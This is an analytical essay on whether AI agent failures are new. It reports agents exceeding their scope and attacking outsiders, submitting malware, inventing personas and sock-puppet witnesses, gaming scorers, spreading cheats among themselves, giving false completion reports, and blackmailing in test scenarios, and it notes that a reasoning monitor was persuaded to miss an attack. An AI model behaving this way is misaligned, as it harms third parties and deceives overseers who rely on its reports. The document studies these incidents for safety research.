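An unreviewed error did serious damage at Knight Capital, a trading firm unrelated to the Knight Institute. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US stock market regulator, the SEC, describes how the firm installed new code for routing customers' orders to the market, but a technician failed to copy it to one of eight servers. That server still held a program Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused the old program's activation signal, so on 1 August 2012 incoming orders started the old program.

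The old program divided a large order into smaller ones and used to stop once it had bought or sold enough shares. In 2005, Knight had moved the function that counted those shares to another part of the software and had not retested the program. This time, it kept sending orders. It turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in about 45 minutes, roughly 1,500 a second, and Knight lost more than $460 million.

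If wrong actions occur at a rate *r*, and people take time *t*ₙ to notice them and *t*ₛ to stop them, the number that take effect is:

*N* = *r* × (*t*ₙ + *t*ₛ)

If a person had been required to confirm each trade, and had taken ten seconds over each one, at most 270 trades could have gone through in the same 45 minutes. That would have limited the damage even if the person never noticed anything wrong. Review slows an agent down as well as catching its errors, so removing review can increase both *r* and *t*ₙ.

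Knight had people monitoring its trading. Before the market opened, an internal system sent a group of staff 97 emails mentioning an error in the router, but they generally did not read such messages. Senior employees saw the unwanted shares build up soon after trading began. Their monitoring tool raised no alarms, did not show the limits for each account and lagged when trading was heavy. The technology team then tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers that had it, but this made things worse because the old program started on those servers too.

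The SEC says in its order that the speed of automated trading can turn an "otherwise manageable error into an extreme event", which is almost a definition of an amplified failure. The error was an incomplete installation, which a second technician could have found with a simple check.

### A worm that copied itself too often

The Morris worm also went out of control because nobody had to approve its actions. Robert Tappan Morris, a Cornell graduate student, released it onto the internet on 2 November 1988 to demonstrate weaknesses in network security. According to the Second Circuit's *United States v. Morris* (1991), he designed it to spread widely while using little of each computer's time. Before copying itself to a computer, the worm checked for an existing copy. Morris worried that programmers would protect their computers by making them falsely report a copy, so he had the worm copy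 itself anyway every seventh time a computer reported one.

Morris had underestimated how often the worm would check whether a computer already had a copy. Copies piled up until computers crashed at universities, military sites and medical research facilities. Spafford writes in *A Failure to Learn from the Past* that the worm reached thousands of machines and disrupted the internet for many days. A failure can also block the means of stopping it, as this one did. Morris and a friend sent out an anonymous message explaining how to kill the worm, but it arrived too late because the worm had clogged the network.

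### Pauses and tight coupling

The sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of normal accidents explains why a pause can matter so much. In *Getting to Catastrophe*, Perrow (2012) defines a normal accident as one in which everyone tries hard to be safe, but two or more failures interact in an unexpected way and set off a cascade. Such accidents require complex interactions between parts and tight coupling, so that a failure in one part quickly spreads to others. *Accidents, Normal*, an encyclopedia entry on the theory, lists signs of tight coupling, including processes that allow no delay and have little slack. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since its staff can replace an absent teacher or postpone a bad decision.

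An approval step adds a delay, so removing it couples an agent more tightly to whatever it controls, but does not make the interactions more complex. Under the theory, a small mistake is therefore likely to spread further without review, though it need not be a new type of mistake.

The Three Mile Island accident shows both the value and the limits of human control. Four failures interacted, and the operators made the situation worse by following their training. About two hours later, someone who had just arrived realised what was wrong and may have saved the rest of the core. A reviewer who comes to a problem fresh can be more useful than one who has watched it from the start.

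Perrow would probably not call Knight's loss a normal accident, because the firm had not tried very hard to prevent it. According to *Accidents, Normal*, preventable failures of single components are vastly more common than accidents caused by interactions. Agent accidents may follow the same pattern, in which case ordinary precautions would prevent most of them.

### Fixed rules and open-ended requests

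Like agents, Knight's router and the Morris worm acted without approval, moved too fast for people to follow, and surprised the people who had set them running. But they followed fixed rules, so a programmer who read Knight's old trading program could have worked out that it would never stop. Morris got a number wrong, and he could have found the mistake by testing the worm on a small network.

An agent receives a request in ordinary language and has to work out what it covers. "Get rid of that email" does not specify whether the agent may damage anything else, or whether the person asking has the right to delete it. If the agent gets this wrong, no single line of code contains the mistake. Chat models also interpret open-ended requests but don't carry them out, whereas an agent without human review does both.

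### Six agents and twenty researchers

In *Agents of Chaos*, published in February 2026, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues observed six agents in this position. They gave the agents email accounts, lasting memory, access to the chat service Discord and the ability to run commands on their own virtual computers. The agents used OpenClaw with either Kimi K2.5 or Claude Opus 4.6, and could edit their own instructions. Each agent had an owner who controlled its settings. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers tried to make the agents fail.

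The paper reports eleven case studies of failures, along with some attacks that did not work. Shapira and colleagues wanted to show that the weaknesses exist, which takes only one example of each, so they report no failure rates.

Several agents obeyed people who were not their owners. Two of them listed, created and moved files for a researcher with no authority over them. Another researcher told an agent called Ash that he urgently needed some information. Ash sent him a list of 124 emails, most of which had nothing to do with him, and later the full text of nine.

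The agents refused requests that looked clearly harmful, such as forging an email's sender or altering a bank account number in stored messages. One refused to reveal a social security number contained in an email, but disclosed it when asked to forward the whole email. The agents seemed to judge whether a request looked harmful more than whether the person had a right to make it. A simple chat model answers only one person, so it can't confuse its owner with a stranger in this way. But the mistake comes from dealing with several people, and an agent could make it at any level of autonomy.

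### The email that survived

In the best-known of the disproportionate-action cases, a researcher asked Ash to keep a fictional password secret and then to delete the email that contained it. Ash had no tool for deleting emails. When she kept insisting, it suggested resetting the whole email account, which it called a "nuclear" option. She approved this, and approved it again when Ash asked a second time. Ash then wiped its own email setup and lost access to its mail.

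Ash reported that the secret was gone. The owner checked the email provider's website and found the message still in the mailbox, because the reset had affected only the local software. The owner had to reinstall that software, which had taken a long time to set up. Shapira and colleagues write in their discussion that the agent deleted the owner's "entire mail server", but their case report describes this smaller loss.

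A person did review this action and approved it twice, but the account belonged to someone else. An approval step would have helped only if the harness had sent the request to the owner.

In another case, human involvement made the agent's behaviour worse. Ash had published researchers' names without their consent, and one of them rejected every remedy as insufficient. Ash removed the names from its memory files and eventually agreed to leave the server. It announced "I'm done responding" more than a dozen times but answered whenever someone new wrote to it. The owner ended the episode by telling Ash that the server was Ash's and to kick out anyone who wanted Ash to leave.

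Shapira and colleagues consider false reports a distinctive risk of agents, because people and other software may rely on those reports in later decisions. The false booking is a failure of the same type. False reports matter more when nobody approves actions in advance. The owner can then check only what has already happened, and if he relies on the agent's false report, he will not know that anything needs fixing.

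Most of the agents' actions began with a request from a person. OpenClaw can also wake an agent every 30 minutes to look for work, or run tasks on a schedule, but these features often failed during the study. Even when told to act autonomously, the agents usually asked for detailed instructions. But a request from a person did not mean that the owner reviewed the actions that followed. Ash's owner, for example, approved none of the steps in the reset. The study therefore provides good evidence about agents that act without their owner's approval, but little evidence about agents that choose their own work for days.

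The closest it came to that was an exchange between two agents, Ash and Flux, that lasted at least nine days. A researcher had told each to answer the other's messages, and they eventually worked towards new goals of their own, such as creating a protocol for coordinating agents.

Short requests could also start processes that kept running after the task was reported complete. When a researcher asked Ash to keep checking whether a file was up to date, Ash started two background scripts that would run forever, and reported "Setup Complete!" When the researcher asked about doing the same for ten files, Ash correctly listed the problems this would cause, but left the existing scripts running.

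### Fundamental or contingent?

Shapira and colleagues distinguish contingent failures, which better engineering can probably fix, from fundamental ones, which may require a different design. Ash's missing delete tool looks contingent, but they consider prompt injection fundamental. Some failures have both contingent and fundamental parts. For example, Ash promised to reply "silently via email only" and then posted the reply in a public channel. Developers can give an agent a private workspace, but it may still fail to keep track of who can see its messages.

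This distinction concerns how hard a failure is to fix, not whether it is new. Prompt injection is fundamental but not new, because it also affects chat models. A missing delete tool is easy to fix, but it matters only to a system that is supposed to delete things.

Shapira and colleagues call the risks of autonomy and access "qualitatively new" because small mistakes "can be amplified into irreversible system-level actions". That reason better supports calling the risks amplified than calling them new. Whether an action can be undone also depends more on the action than on who approved it. Nobody can recall a letter after posting it, whether an agent or a careful person wrote it. Railway, the cloud provider in the PocketOS case, made deletions easier to undo by adding a delay, without making the agents that used it any less autonomous.

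### Who is responsible?

Shapira and colleagues ask whether the fault for the email reset lies with the researcher who requested it, the agent, the owner who set no access controls, the developers of OpenClaw, or the company that trained the model. They call responsibility a central unresolved challenge.

Ash's reset is the failure mode under the definitions reliability engineers use, and the dispute over blame is one of its effects. Unclear responsibility does not describe how the agent failed, because Ash would have wiped the same software even if a contract had made the owner liable for everything.

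Unclear responsibility can also be a cause. The 97 emails at Knight went to a group, and apparently it was nobody's job to act on them. If one person had been responsible for reading them, the firm might have found the error before the market opened. In an analysis of the whole company, "nobody responds to warnings" could be the failure mode rather than a cause.

Blame was easier to assign when older automation failed. US rules already required brokers to control the risks of their market access and their chief executives to certify those controls every year. The SEC held Knight responsible in a settlement, though the firm neither admitted nor denied the findings. Morris was convicted even though he had not meant to crash anything, because the court decided that prosecutors had to prove only that he intended to access the computers without authorisation.

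Agents make such cases harder because more parties shape what happens, and a stranger can change an agent's behaviour just by writing to it. But lawmakers could still assign responsibility in advance, as they did for brokers, without knowing exactly how the model reaches its decisions.

### Putting the reviewer back

The removal test here means restoring human review while leaving the model, tools and task unchanged. None of these studies ran this test as a controlled experiment, but the email case suggests what would happen. Ash proposed the reset before anyone approved it. With review, the owner would presumably have refused, which would have saved his software, but Ash would still have made a bad proposal. The failure therefore looks amplified.

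Misjudging when to ask for approval is an exception, because an agent that must ask about every action can't make that mistake. A chat model makes a similar mistake when it guesses what a vague question means instead of asking. But a chat model doesn't have to judge whether an action exceeds its authority, so the agent's failure is partly new.

The prediction test has no result yet because Shapira and colleagues did not test the same models in ordinary chats. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* proposes a procedure that could help. Evaluators would first run an agent without a user, then gradually increase human involvement until the agent reached a chosen success rate. If they also recorded the errors at each stage, they could see how many the user was catching.

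The repair test gives a mixed result because the old remedies limit speed and damage well but do much less about misunderstood requests, a problem agents inherit from chat models. The SEC faulted Knight for not comparing the orders that left its router with those that entered, and for not linking its financial limits to an automatic stop. Developers can put similar limits on an agent's payments or deletions, and these work even when nobody is watching. But they cannot write an equally simple rule for whether resetting an account is a reasonable way to remove one email.

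A human reviewer could detect many of these failures by looking at a single step. An owner who saw the proposed reset or the request for 124 emails would have had good reason to stop it. The endless scripts are harder to spot from the agent's cheerful message, but a list of running programs would show them.

Failures caused by a lack of human review have many precedents. Automated systems have long acted too fast for their supervisors to keep up, and human assistants have given files to confident strangers or exceeded their authority while the boss was away. An agent's misreading of an open-ended request is new compared with the failures of the router and the worm, but chat models and human assistants already misread such requests.

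Removing human review therefore makes existing failures worse but does not by itself create a new kind. How much worse depends on how many errors the reviewer was catching, how fast the agent acts, and whether anyone can undo the result.

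## Is it new when an agent breaks rules to finish its task?

Suppose the traveller tells her agent to get 50 people registered for the conference. By Friday only 38 have signed up, so the agent registers 12 invented delegates. Nobody has attacked the agent, and all its tools work, but it has reached her number without doing what she wanted. Researchers call this specification gaming, or reward hacking, which means meeting the stated measure of success in an unintended way.

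Now suppose she has also told the agent to write to people only in her name, and it writes to undecided delegates as a made-up professor. Clearer instructions could have stopped it from inventing delegates, but it used the false name even though she had already forbidden that. Recent incidents have involved both loopholes and broken rules, which is partly why people disagree about whether these incidents are new.

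### The boat that never finished

Years before chatbots became popular, programs that learn from scores were finding ways to score well without doing what their designers intended. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) describes a hypothetical cleaning robot that is rewarded for seeing no mess, so it switches off its camera. The paper also warns of harmful side effects, such as the robot knocking over a vase because this lets it clean faster.

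Later that year, OpenAI published what became the classic example. Its researchers had trained an agent to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that gives points for hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and drove in circles to hit them, catching fire and crashing into other boats. It never finished the race, but its score was on average about 20% higher than human players' scores.

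The boat learned from the same score it exploited, and nobody had given it instructions that it could disobey. A language-model agent usually receives no score while it works, so if it games a task, it is probably repeating a habit from training. It also has many more ways to game a task than the boat did, because it can write to people.

### Nineteen actions in ten runs

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. In July 2026 it gave seven models a "capture the flag" exercise, in which an agent has to find a protected piece of data on a simulated network. In ten of the 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 actions on the live internet that went beyond the intended scope of the test, according to AISI's *Incident Report*.

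Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these 19 actions. It overstepped in nine of its 43 runs (21%), according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. The remaining five models took none in 44 runs. Most of the 19 actions belonged to one long sequence by a single agent, so they were not independent.

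In that sequence, Mythos 5 searched GitHub for words related to its task and found a project unrelated to the exercise. It proposed a code change containing malware to that project. It then invented several people to persuade the maintainer to accept the change, and sent emails and files to real people.

SC Media reported that when Sinan Can Demir, an outsider, warned the maintainer about the malware, the agent tried to discredit him from a second account. Extracts published by the software developer Willison (2026) show that the agent planned to wait a few minutes before posting from the second account so that the comment would look independent. It then used the first account to thank the second for its "independent verification".

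The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. AISI staff noticed the incident only because data was leaving one of their systems through Tor, a network that hides the source of internet traffic.

AISI calls the behaviour "possible, sustained, and new", but gives several reasons for caution. It had deliberately given the agents open internet access and turned off the developers' filters against cyberattacks. In some runs the task prompt was wrong and made the exercise seem impossible to solve within its intended scope, although agents also overstepped in runs with correct instructions. Nobody had told the agents not to deceive people. AISI also couldn't determine whether the agent had treated its targets as real or as part of the exercise.

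### Asking the agent what it was doing

Mythos 5 had described the people it attacked as "personas". If it had good reason to think they were simulated, the incident would be an honest mistake about its surroundings. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation for AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*.

The researchers started from a point just before the agent submitted the malicious code. The harness summarised long runs, so they could change the agent's record of earlier events by editing a summary. They first removed misleading words such as "persona", then added up to 16 statements suggesting that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the exercise, or that the internet was real. The model then either continued its task with simulated tools or answered questions about the situation.

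With about four added statements, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would be out of scope and harm a real person. But when it continued the task, it attacked in every run, even with all 16 statements. After the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in three of 25 runs.

Five of the six other models in the main comparison also frequently attacked in situations where they said an attack would harm real people. The number of models with a clear gap between what they said and what they did fell from six to three when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real. Asking about harm also draws a model's attention to it, while a model at work has to think of it unprompted. Models reasoned about real-world harm in only 11% to 57% of the runs where they attacked. A closer comparison would, without mentioning harm, ask the model to write down what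 it would do next.

Mythos 5's reasons for calling the maintainer simulated were poor. One was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, supposedly a sign of a planted target, though many human programmers keep such files. Another was that the exercise had to be solvable, so the maintainer must be part of it. Järviniemi and colleagues identified 15 kinds of invalid argument, all supporting the conclusion that let the attack continue. If these were ordinary reasoning errors, some should have supported the opposite conclusion.

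Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning", meaning that the model reaches a conclusion partly because it is useful for the task. They suggest that training may have rewarded models for reasoning this way, but they had little information about the training. Anthropic, which had more, found similar biased reasoning in some training runs. This reasoning did not become more common as training went on, which is evidence against training having rewarded it directly. Anthropic could not identify a single cause.

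### Earlier incidents and a very large count

Anthropic made these findings while investigating four other incidents in its own cybersecurity tests, which it describes in *An Alignment Assessment of Recent Cybersecurity Incidents*. The prompts told Claude models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. In one incident, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the main public registry for Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and one of them leaked a password or key that the model used to enter a security company's database.

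Anthropic describes two problems in these incidents: biased reasoning about whether the targets were real, and recklessness in pursuing the task. It had seen milder cases of both before. An earlier model had searched for users' login details, and another had justified price-fixing in a simulated business after calling the practice unethical. Anthropic therefore concludes that the incidents were more severe but not "categorically new failure modes in our models".

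For its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026, METR examined internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, along with incidents the companies reported. It looked for attempts to avoid detection and for overreach, meaning that an agent knowingly goes beyond the user's limits. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents facing hard tasks "routinely" took deceptive or overreaching actions to complete them or appear to. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent took egregious actions to gain long-term power.

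That exception covers the well-known "agentic misalignment" experiments that Anthropic published in 2025. In one, an agent at a fictional company read emails that showed an executive was planning to replace it and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs. In another version, it blackmailed him in 55% of the runs where it said the situation was real and 7% of the runs where it said it was being tested.

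These experiments showed that models could choose blackmail, but the researchers had written the story to leave them few other options. METR gave such demonstrations little weight. Kutasov and colleagues later used ethical-advice training to almost eliminate misconduct in similar fictional tests, but good results on artificial tests are also limited evidence. Anthropic writes that its pre-release checks gave no warning of misconduct as severe as Mythos 5's.

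Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*, an Axios article of 26 September 2026, that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models had done something problematic. The figure came from unnamed sources and included failed attempts as well as successful ones. Some incidents came from tests designed to provoke misconduct, and most were not known to have caused harm outside the tests.

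Such a total is a poor measure of how often agents misbehave, because companies conduct hundreds of thousands of test runs or more. Twenty thousand incidents would be 4% of 500,000 runs but only 0.4% of five million. Severe cases seem much rarer. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts, many of them unrelated to cybersecurity, and found no incidents as serious as the four it already knew about. It looked first for signs of internet access, so the search did not count all rule-breaking.

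### Is "rogue" the right word?

Many news reports said that these agents had "gone rogue". Glyn Moody, in Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026), calls the phrase an unhelpful anthropomorphism that makes for good headlines and hides the important issues. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, thinks the word "rogue" can hide the human decisions that made the incident possible. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," she says in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*. She connects the behaviour to the older problem of reward hacking.

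In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, the security expert Schneier (2026) compares the agents to a genie that grants a wish literally. After reading AISI's prompt, he concluded that the models had found loopholes in the rules instead of breaking them. A reader's comment on his post quotes the prompt's instruction to keep trying "different methods and tools". Willison found the attacks "entirely unsurprising", given the open internet and disabled filters.

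These critics are right that the agents were pursuing the task people had given them. Anthropic likewise found no sign of other goals in its four incidents. But an agent can ignore a limit on how it may complete a task without having goals of its own. A delivery driver who runs red lights to arrive on time is still making the delivery, even though the employer didn't ask the driver to run them.

Schneier's reading explains the original prompt better than it explains the later experiments, because an agent that attacks after receiving a rule against it has done more than find a loophole. But the rule appeared in a summary that also described the attack as the plan, so Mythos 5 had contradictory information in those three runs. Järviniemi and colleagues point out that people normally put such rules in the main instructions, where this one might have had more effect.

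Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing company Apollo Research, told Scientific American that agents from several developers have repeatedly chosen unauthorised routes when these looked useful, even though the developers have strong financial reasons to prevent it. He worries more about this pattern than about the words used to describe it. The incidents are easier to understand because the agents had no goal separate from their task, but that doesn't make the behaviour easy to remove.

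METR uses "rogue deployment" more narrowly, for agents that run autonomously without people's knowledge or permission. AISI's agents do not fit this definition because AISI had started them and given them internet access. They also did not escape from a sandbox, a sealed environment that isolates a test from other systems.

### Three meanings of "new"

When AISI called the behaviour "new", it could have meant that the mechanism was new, that nobody had seen it in the real world before, or that a model had become capable enough to carry it out. Each claim needs different evidence.

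AISI mostly supports the second. It writes that it had never before seen risks from autonomy and deception appear so clearly in the real world without specific prompting. However, a failure may first be observed long after it first occurs. One of Anthropic's four incidents happened in January 2026, when an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems, but Anthropic discovered it only in August, having missed the relevant transcripts in its first search.

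The January case is a precedent for an agent attacking outsiders to finish a test, but not for everything that happened at AISI. Anthropic reports that Claude never tried to hide evidence in its four incidents, whereas AISI's agent edited its earlier comments and invented witnesses. AISI may therefore have been the first to observe an agent deceiving real people in this way, and Anthropic may still be right that the underlying misconduct was familiar. But Anthropic was comparing against its own earlier models, many of which already worked as agents, so its conclusion does not settle whether the failure is new compared with chat models.

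To gather evidence on capability, Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios based on the incident. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and the main reason that appeared in its reasoning when it did not.

| Model | Runs with attempted delivery | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
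| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 got the same score for different reasons. GPT-5.5 mostly held back because an attack looked too difficult, so a more capable model with the same tendencies might have tried it. OpenAI's later models did try more often. This fits the view that greater capability turns an old tendency into new behaviour.

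Capability can't be the whole explanation, because Mythos 5.1 hardly ever attacked. Anthropic's newer models may have become better behaved, or better at recognising tests. They often wrote in their reasoning that they might be in a test, whereas Mythos 5 did so in only 2% of runs. GPT-6 Astra's result is also hard to interpret, because in 89% of runs it correctly stated that its tool results were fabricated.

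### Testing the mechanism

The best evidence from the removal test comes from Anthropic, which took away the task but kept the information. It showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the tool results from one of its incidents, one at a time and without the earlier history. These copies were much more likely to recognise signs of a real system than the agent had been while working. Järviniemi and colleagues also found that Mythos 5 called the maintainer simulated more often as it continued the task, although the evidence did not support that claim.

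Pursuing the task therefore seems to have affected the model's judgement as well as its actions. This suggests a failure that is new compared with those of a chat model answering a single question. But the separate copies also lacked the long history, so the length of the run may have contributed.

In the prediction test, models' answers to direct questions predicted their actions poorly. Models that consistently said an attack would harm real people differed widely in how often they attacked. Tests of whole agents matched their behavior more closely. Mythos 5 overstepped about seven times as often as GPT-5.6 Sol in the original exercise and attempted delivery about nine times as often in the simulations. But the researchers designed the simulations after the incident, so this does not show that the simulations would have predicted it.

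In the repair test, stating the rule cut Mythos 5's attacks from 25 of 25 runs to three. Claude Opus 4.7, which had attacked a real company in another of Anthropic's incidents, also attacked much less often when the researchers added signs that nobody had authorised the attack. Clearer instructions are the usual remedy for a badly specified task, so their success favours the label "amplified". Mythos 5 still attacked in three runs, so an instruction is not enough where one failure could do serious harm.

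AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes the institute's other repairs: tighter limits on internet access, live monitoring and redesigned tests. These work whatever the agent's reasons, so they reveal little about why it breaks rules. Anthropic found that training helped too. Adding more training environments aimed at good behaviour reduced biased reasoning on a separate test.

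The result of the detection test depends on what people inspect. Demir found the malware by examining the proposed code, without seeing the rest of the run. The supposedly independent witness was harder to detect from outside, but the agent's tool log showed both accounts. Reading the agent's reasoning could make detection worse. In Anthropic's experiments, a monitor that read the reasoning would have missed the malicious Python package because Mythos 5 had persuaded it that the targets were simulated. Monitors designed to block dangerous actions as they happened reliably caught the same behaviour.

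The racing boat is a good precedent for agents that pursue a measure at the expense of its purpose, and better measures help with both. It is a weaker precedent for the excuses, because the boat produced no reasoning. Chat models made such excuses before agents became common. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues showed that a hint in the prompt could lead a model to a wrong answer, which the model then justified with plausible reasons that never mentioned the hint. Human fraudsters had long used false names and invented witnesses.

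Breaking rules to finish a task is new compared with a simple chat model, which has no continuing task to put ahead of a rule. Compared with earlier learning agents, it is mostly an amplified form of specification gaming. Language gives the agent more ways to reach its target, including deceiving people, and greater capability makes them more likely to work. It is least clear why Mythos 5 sometimes attacked despite an explicit ban. A loophole cannot explain those runs, and the experiments don't show whether the model misread a contradictory summary or put the task ahead of the rule.

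## Do groups of agents fail in ways that single agents do not?

The agent that attacked a software project during AISI's exercise worked alone, but in the same month, July 2026, about 700 of OpenAI's agents together attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which each agent has to break into a program through one specified weakness. It meant to keep the agents isolated from each other, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate, including those that later attacked Hugging Face.

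Two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the attack. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), reconstructs it from the agents' messages and the records of their runs. If 1,200 agents had each cheated separately, the attack would be specification gaming on a larger scale, but it would be a different kind of failure if the group did things that none of its members could have done alone.

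### A message board for 1,200 agents

ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of its targets are impossible to break into through the specified weakness. Agents given impossible tasks started looking for ways to cheat. They noticed that they all used the same internal store of software packages and could see traces of each other's activity there. On the evening of 8 July, one agent used the store to ask for help. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents had joined in, and by 13 July they had sent over 70,000 messages and files.

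The agents soon divided up the work. One handed out hundreds of assignments, and the agents that accepted them often delegated parts to others. When Wijk and colleagues picked 30 agents at random, nine had received work that started with this coordinator. The agents adopted words such as "HOLD" and "VETO" for managing shared resources, set up mailboxes, and began signing messages cryptographically after one accidentally posted in another's name. Coordination sometimes broke down. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a high-stakes proposal and went ahead when none replied.

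The agents spent most of this effort finding ways to deceive the automated scorer for their tasks. They attacked Hugging Face because they hoped to find information there about how the scorer worked. Early on 11 July, one agent found a way to extract data from Hugging Face's servers, and hundreds of others switched to the attack within hours. Over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board in that period took part.

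Many agents wrote that the attack was outside the scope of their task. One continued anyway, reasoning "task impossible, peers doing it". A few considered telling a person, but none did. Agents also restrained each other, but rarely. When one asked whether it could email the owner of a private dataset, another vetoed the idea as social engineering, and the first agent apparently dropped it.

### Agents that risked their own runs

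The group often made progress through experiments that could crash the run of whichever agent performed them. The coordinator assigned some agents to recruit volunteers for these experiments. The volunteers usually had little computing budget left, and recruiters sometimes pressured them. One agent announced that it would try something that might shut it down for good. It never reported back, and the other agents warned each other not to repeat the test.

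An agent working alone can't use the result of an experiment that ends its run, but in a group, other agents can read the result and carry on. Wijk and colleagues judge that the group reached several milestones that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone, often because of such experiments.

The volunteers risked less than they seemed to, because many had concluded that the scorer would fail them whatever they did. Although it had a large budget left, one agent agreed to stop early after reasoning, "own utility maybe already near zero". Another withdrew from an experiment it had proposed, because the danger to its own task seemed too great.

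Most agents also had reasons of their own to join the attack. The investigators had a model sort the stated motives of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. It classified 97 as seeking information about the scorer or access to it, and 21 as seeking to help other agents or return a favour.

### Limits of the investigation

Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, so they left most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. About 5% of the agents in the incident ran on the same model, and nearly all the others ran on an internal research model that the investigators could not query. The analysis agents made several mistakes, and the investigators worry that these agents exaggerated how impressive and well coordinated the group in the incident was. OpenAI could redact non-public information from the report, though Wijk and colleagues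 state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it.

The investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training. One researcher said the agents had learned in training to collaborate with other agents in certain cases. This might explain why they so readily accepted assignments from strangers.

The biggest gap in the evidence on novelty is that nobody gave a single agent as much computing time as the 1,200 had together. The group may have got further partly because it did far more work. The investigators have a well-informed opinion about what one long-running agent could have achieved, but they did not test it.

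### What one accepted cheat does

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, November 2026) provides some of the missing comparisons. It reports 17 controlled experiments with about 20,000 agents, counting an agent once for each round it worked. Vaid preregistered the design and analysis of all 17 experiments before collecting the data.

Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that every correct solution failed. Agents had instructions not to write code just to satisfy the tests, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. Cheating included writing code that recognised the faulty test and returned the wrong answer needed to pass it. In the team experiments, agents could also open a record of their teammates' code, usually with a label showing whether the system had accepted each submission.

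When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, 94% of those who saw a cheat that had been accepted also cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. But a third of team members cheated in the first round, before the record held anything to copy.

Vaid traced these first cheats to a sentence in the team instructions, which said that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests. Of 68 lone agents that received this sentence, 30 cheated, compared with only 4 of 68 team members that had an empty record and did not receive it. The first cheats therefore came from the instructions and not from being in a team.

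Later experiments kept the instructions the same and planted a record. One accepted cheat in that record raised the cheating rate from 44% to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna and from 9% to 86% for GPT-4.1. The table shows other comparisons, all with GPT-5.6 Luna.

| Situation | Cheated | Compared with | Cheated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted cheat shown as a teammate's work | 84 of 84 | Same cheat shown as the agent's own earlier attempt | 72 of 84 |
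| Accepted cheat | 96% | Same cheat, with a line saying an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| Honest agent's warning after the system accepted a cheat | 82% | Same warning about an unlabelled cheat | 20% |
| New problem after seeing an accepted cheat | 70% | New problem after seeing an empty record | 32% |
| Six honest teammates whose code failed | 14% | Empty record | 0% |

The first row is the most relevant to whether groups fail in new ways. Agents copied a cheat 86% of the time even when the record presented it as their own work, so most of the effect does not require a teammate. Similarly, models make more mistakes on long tasks when their history already contains mistakes. The spread of cheating to new problems also depended on the record. When fresh agents took over with only the first agent's notes, 39% cheated, compared with 32% after an empty record.

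Not every model was susceptible. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 cases and reported the faulty test every time. Vaid notes that all the tasks were programming problems with a faulty test, and that most of the experiments planted the first cheat, so the results do not show how often a first cheat would arise in ordinary use.

### From neighbour to neighbour

Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents to test how far one agent's cheating could spread. In each round, every agent saw the latest code of six neighbours, without labels. One planted agent always cheated, and 64 planted agents always submitted honest work. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. On the first problem, the share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds. When the honest agents posted warnings, it reached 12%.

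Group size did not cause this. In a separate experiment with empty records, none of 155 agents in teams of seven cheated, and only two of 159 agents in teams of 256 did. The spread was not inevitable either, since none of the 3,055 agents that worked on a second problem in the networks cheated.

A small difference between agents can matter much more in a network. If *k* agents see each cheat and each copies it with probability *q*, one cheat leads to *kq* new ones on average. With six neighbours, cheating tends to spread if *q* is above one sixth, or about 17%, and to die out if *q* is below that. Starting from one cheat, there would be an average of about 0.35 new cheats at the tenth step if *q* were 15% (0.9¹⁰), but about 6.2 if it were 20% (1.2¹⁰). Agents with these two copying rates would look much alike when tested singly. The calculation ignores overlap between neighbours, which slows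 the spread.

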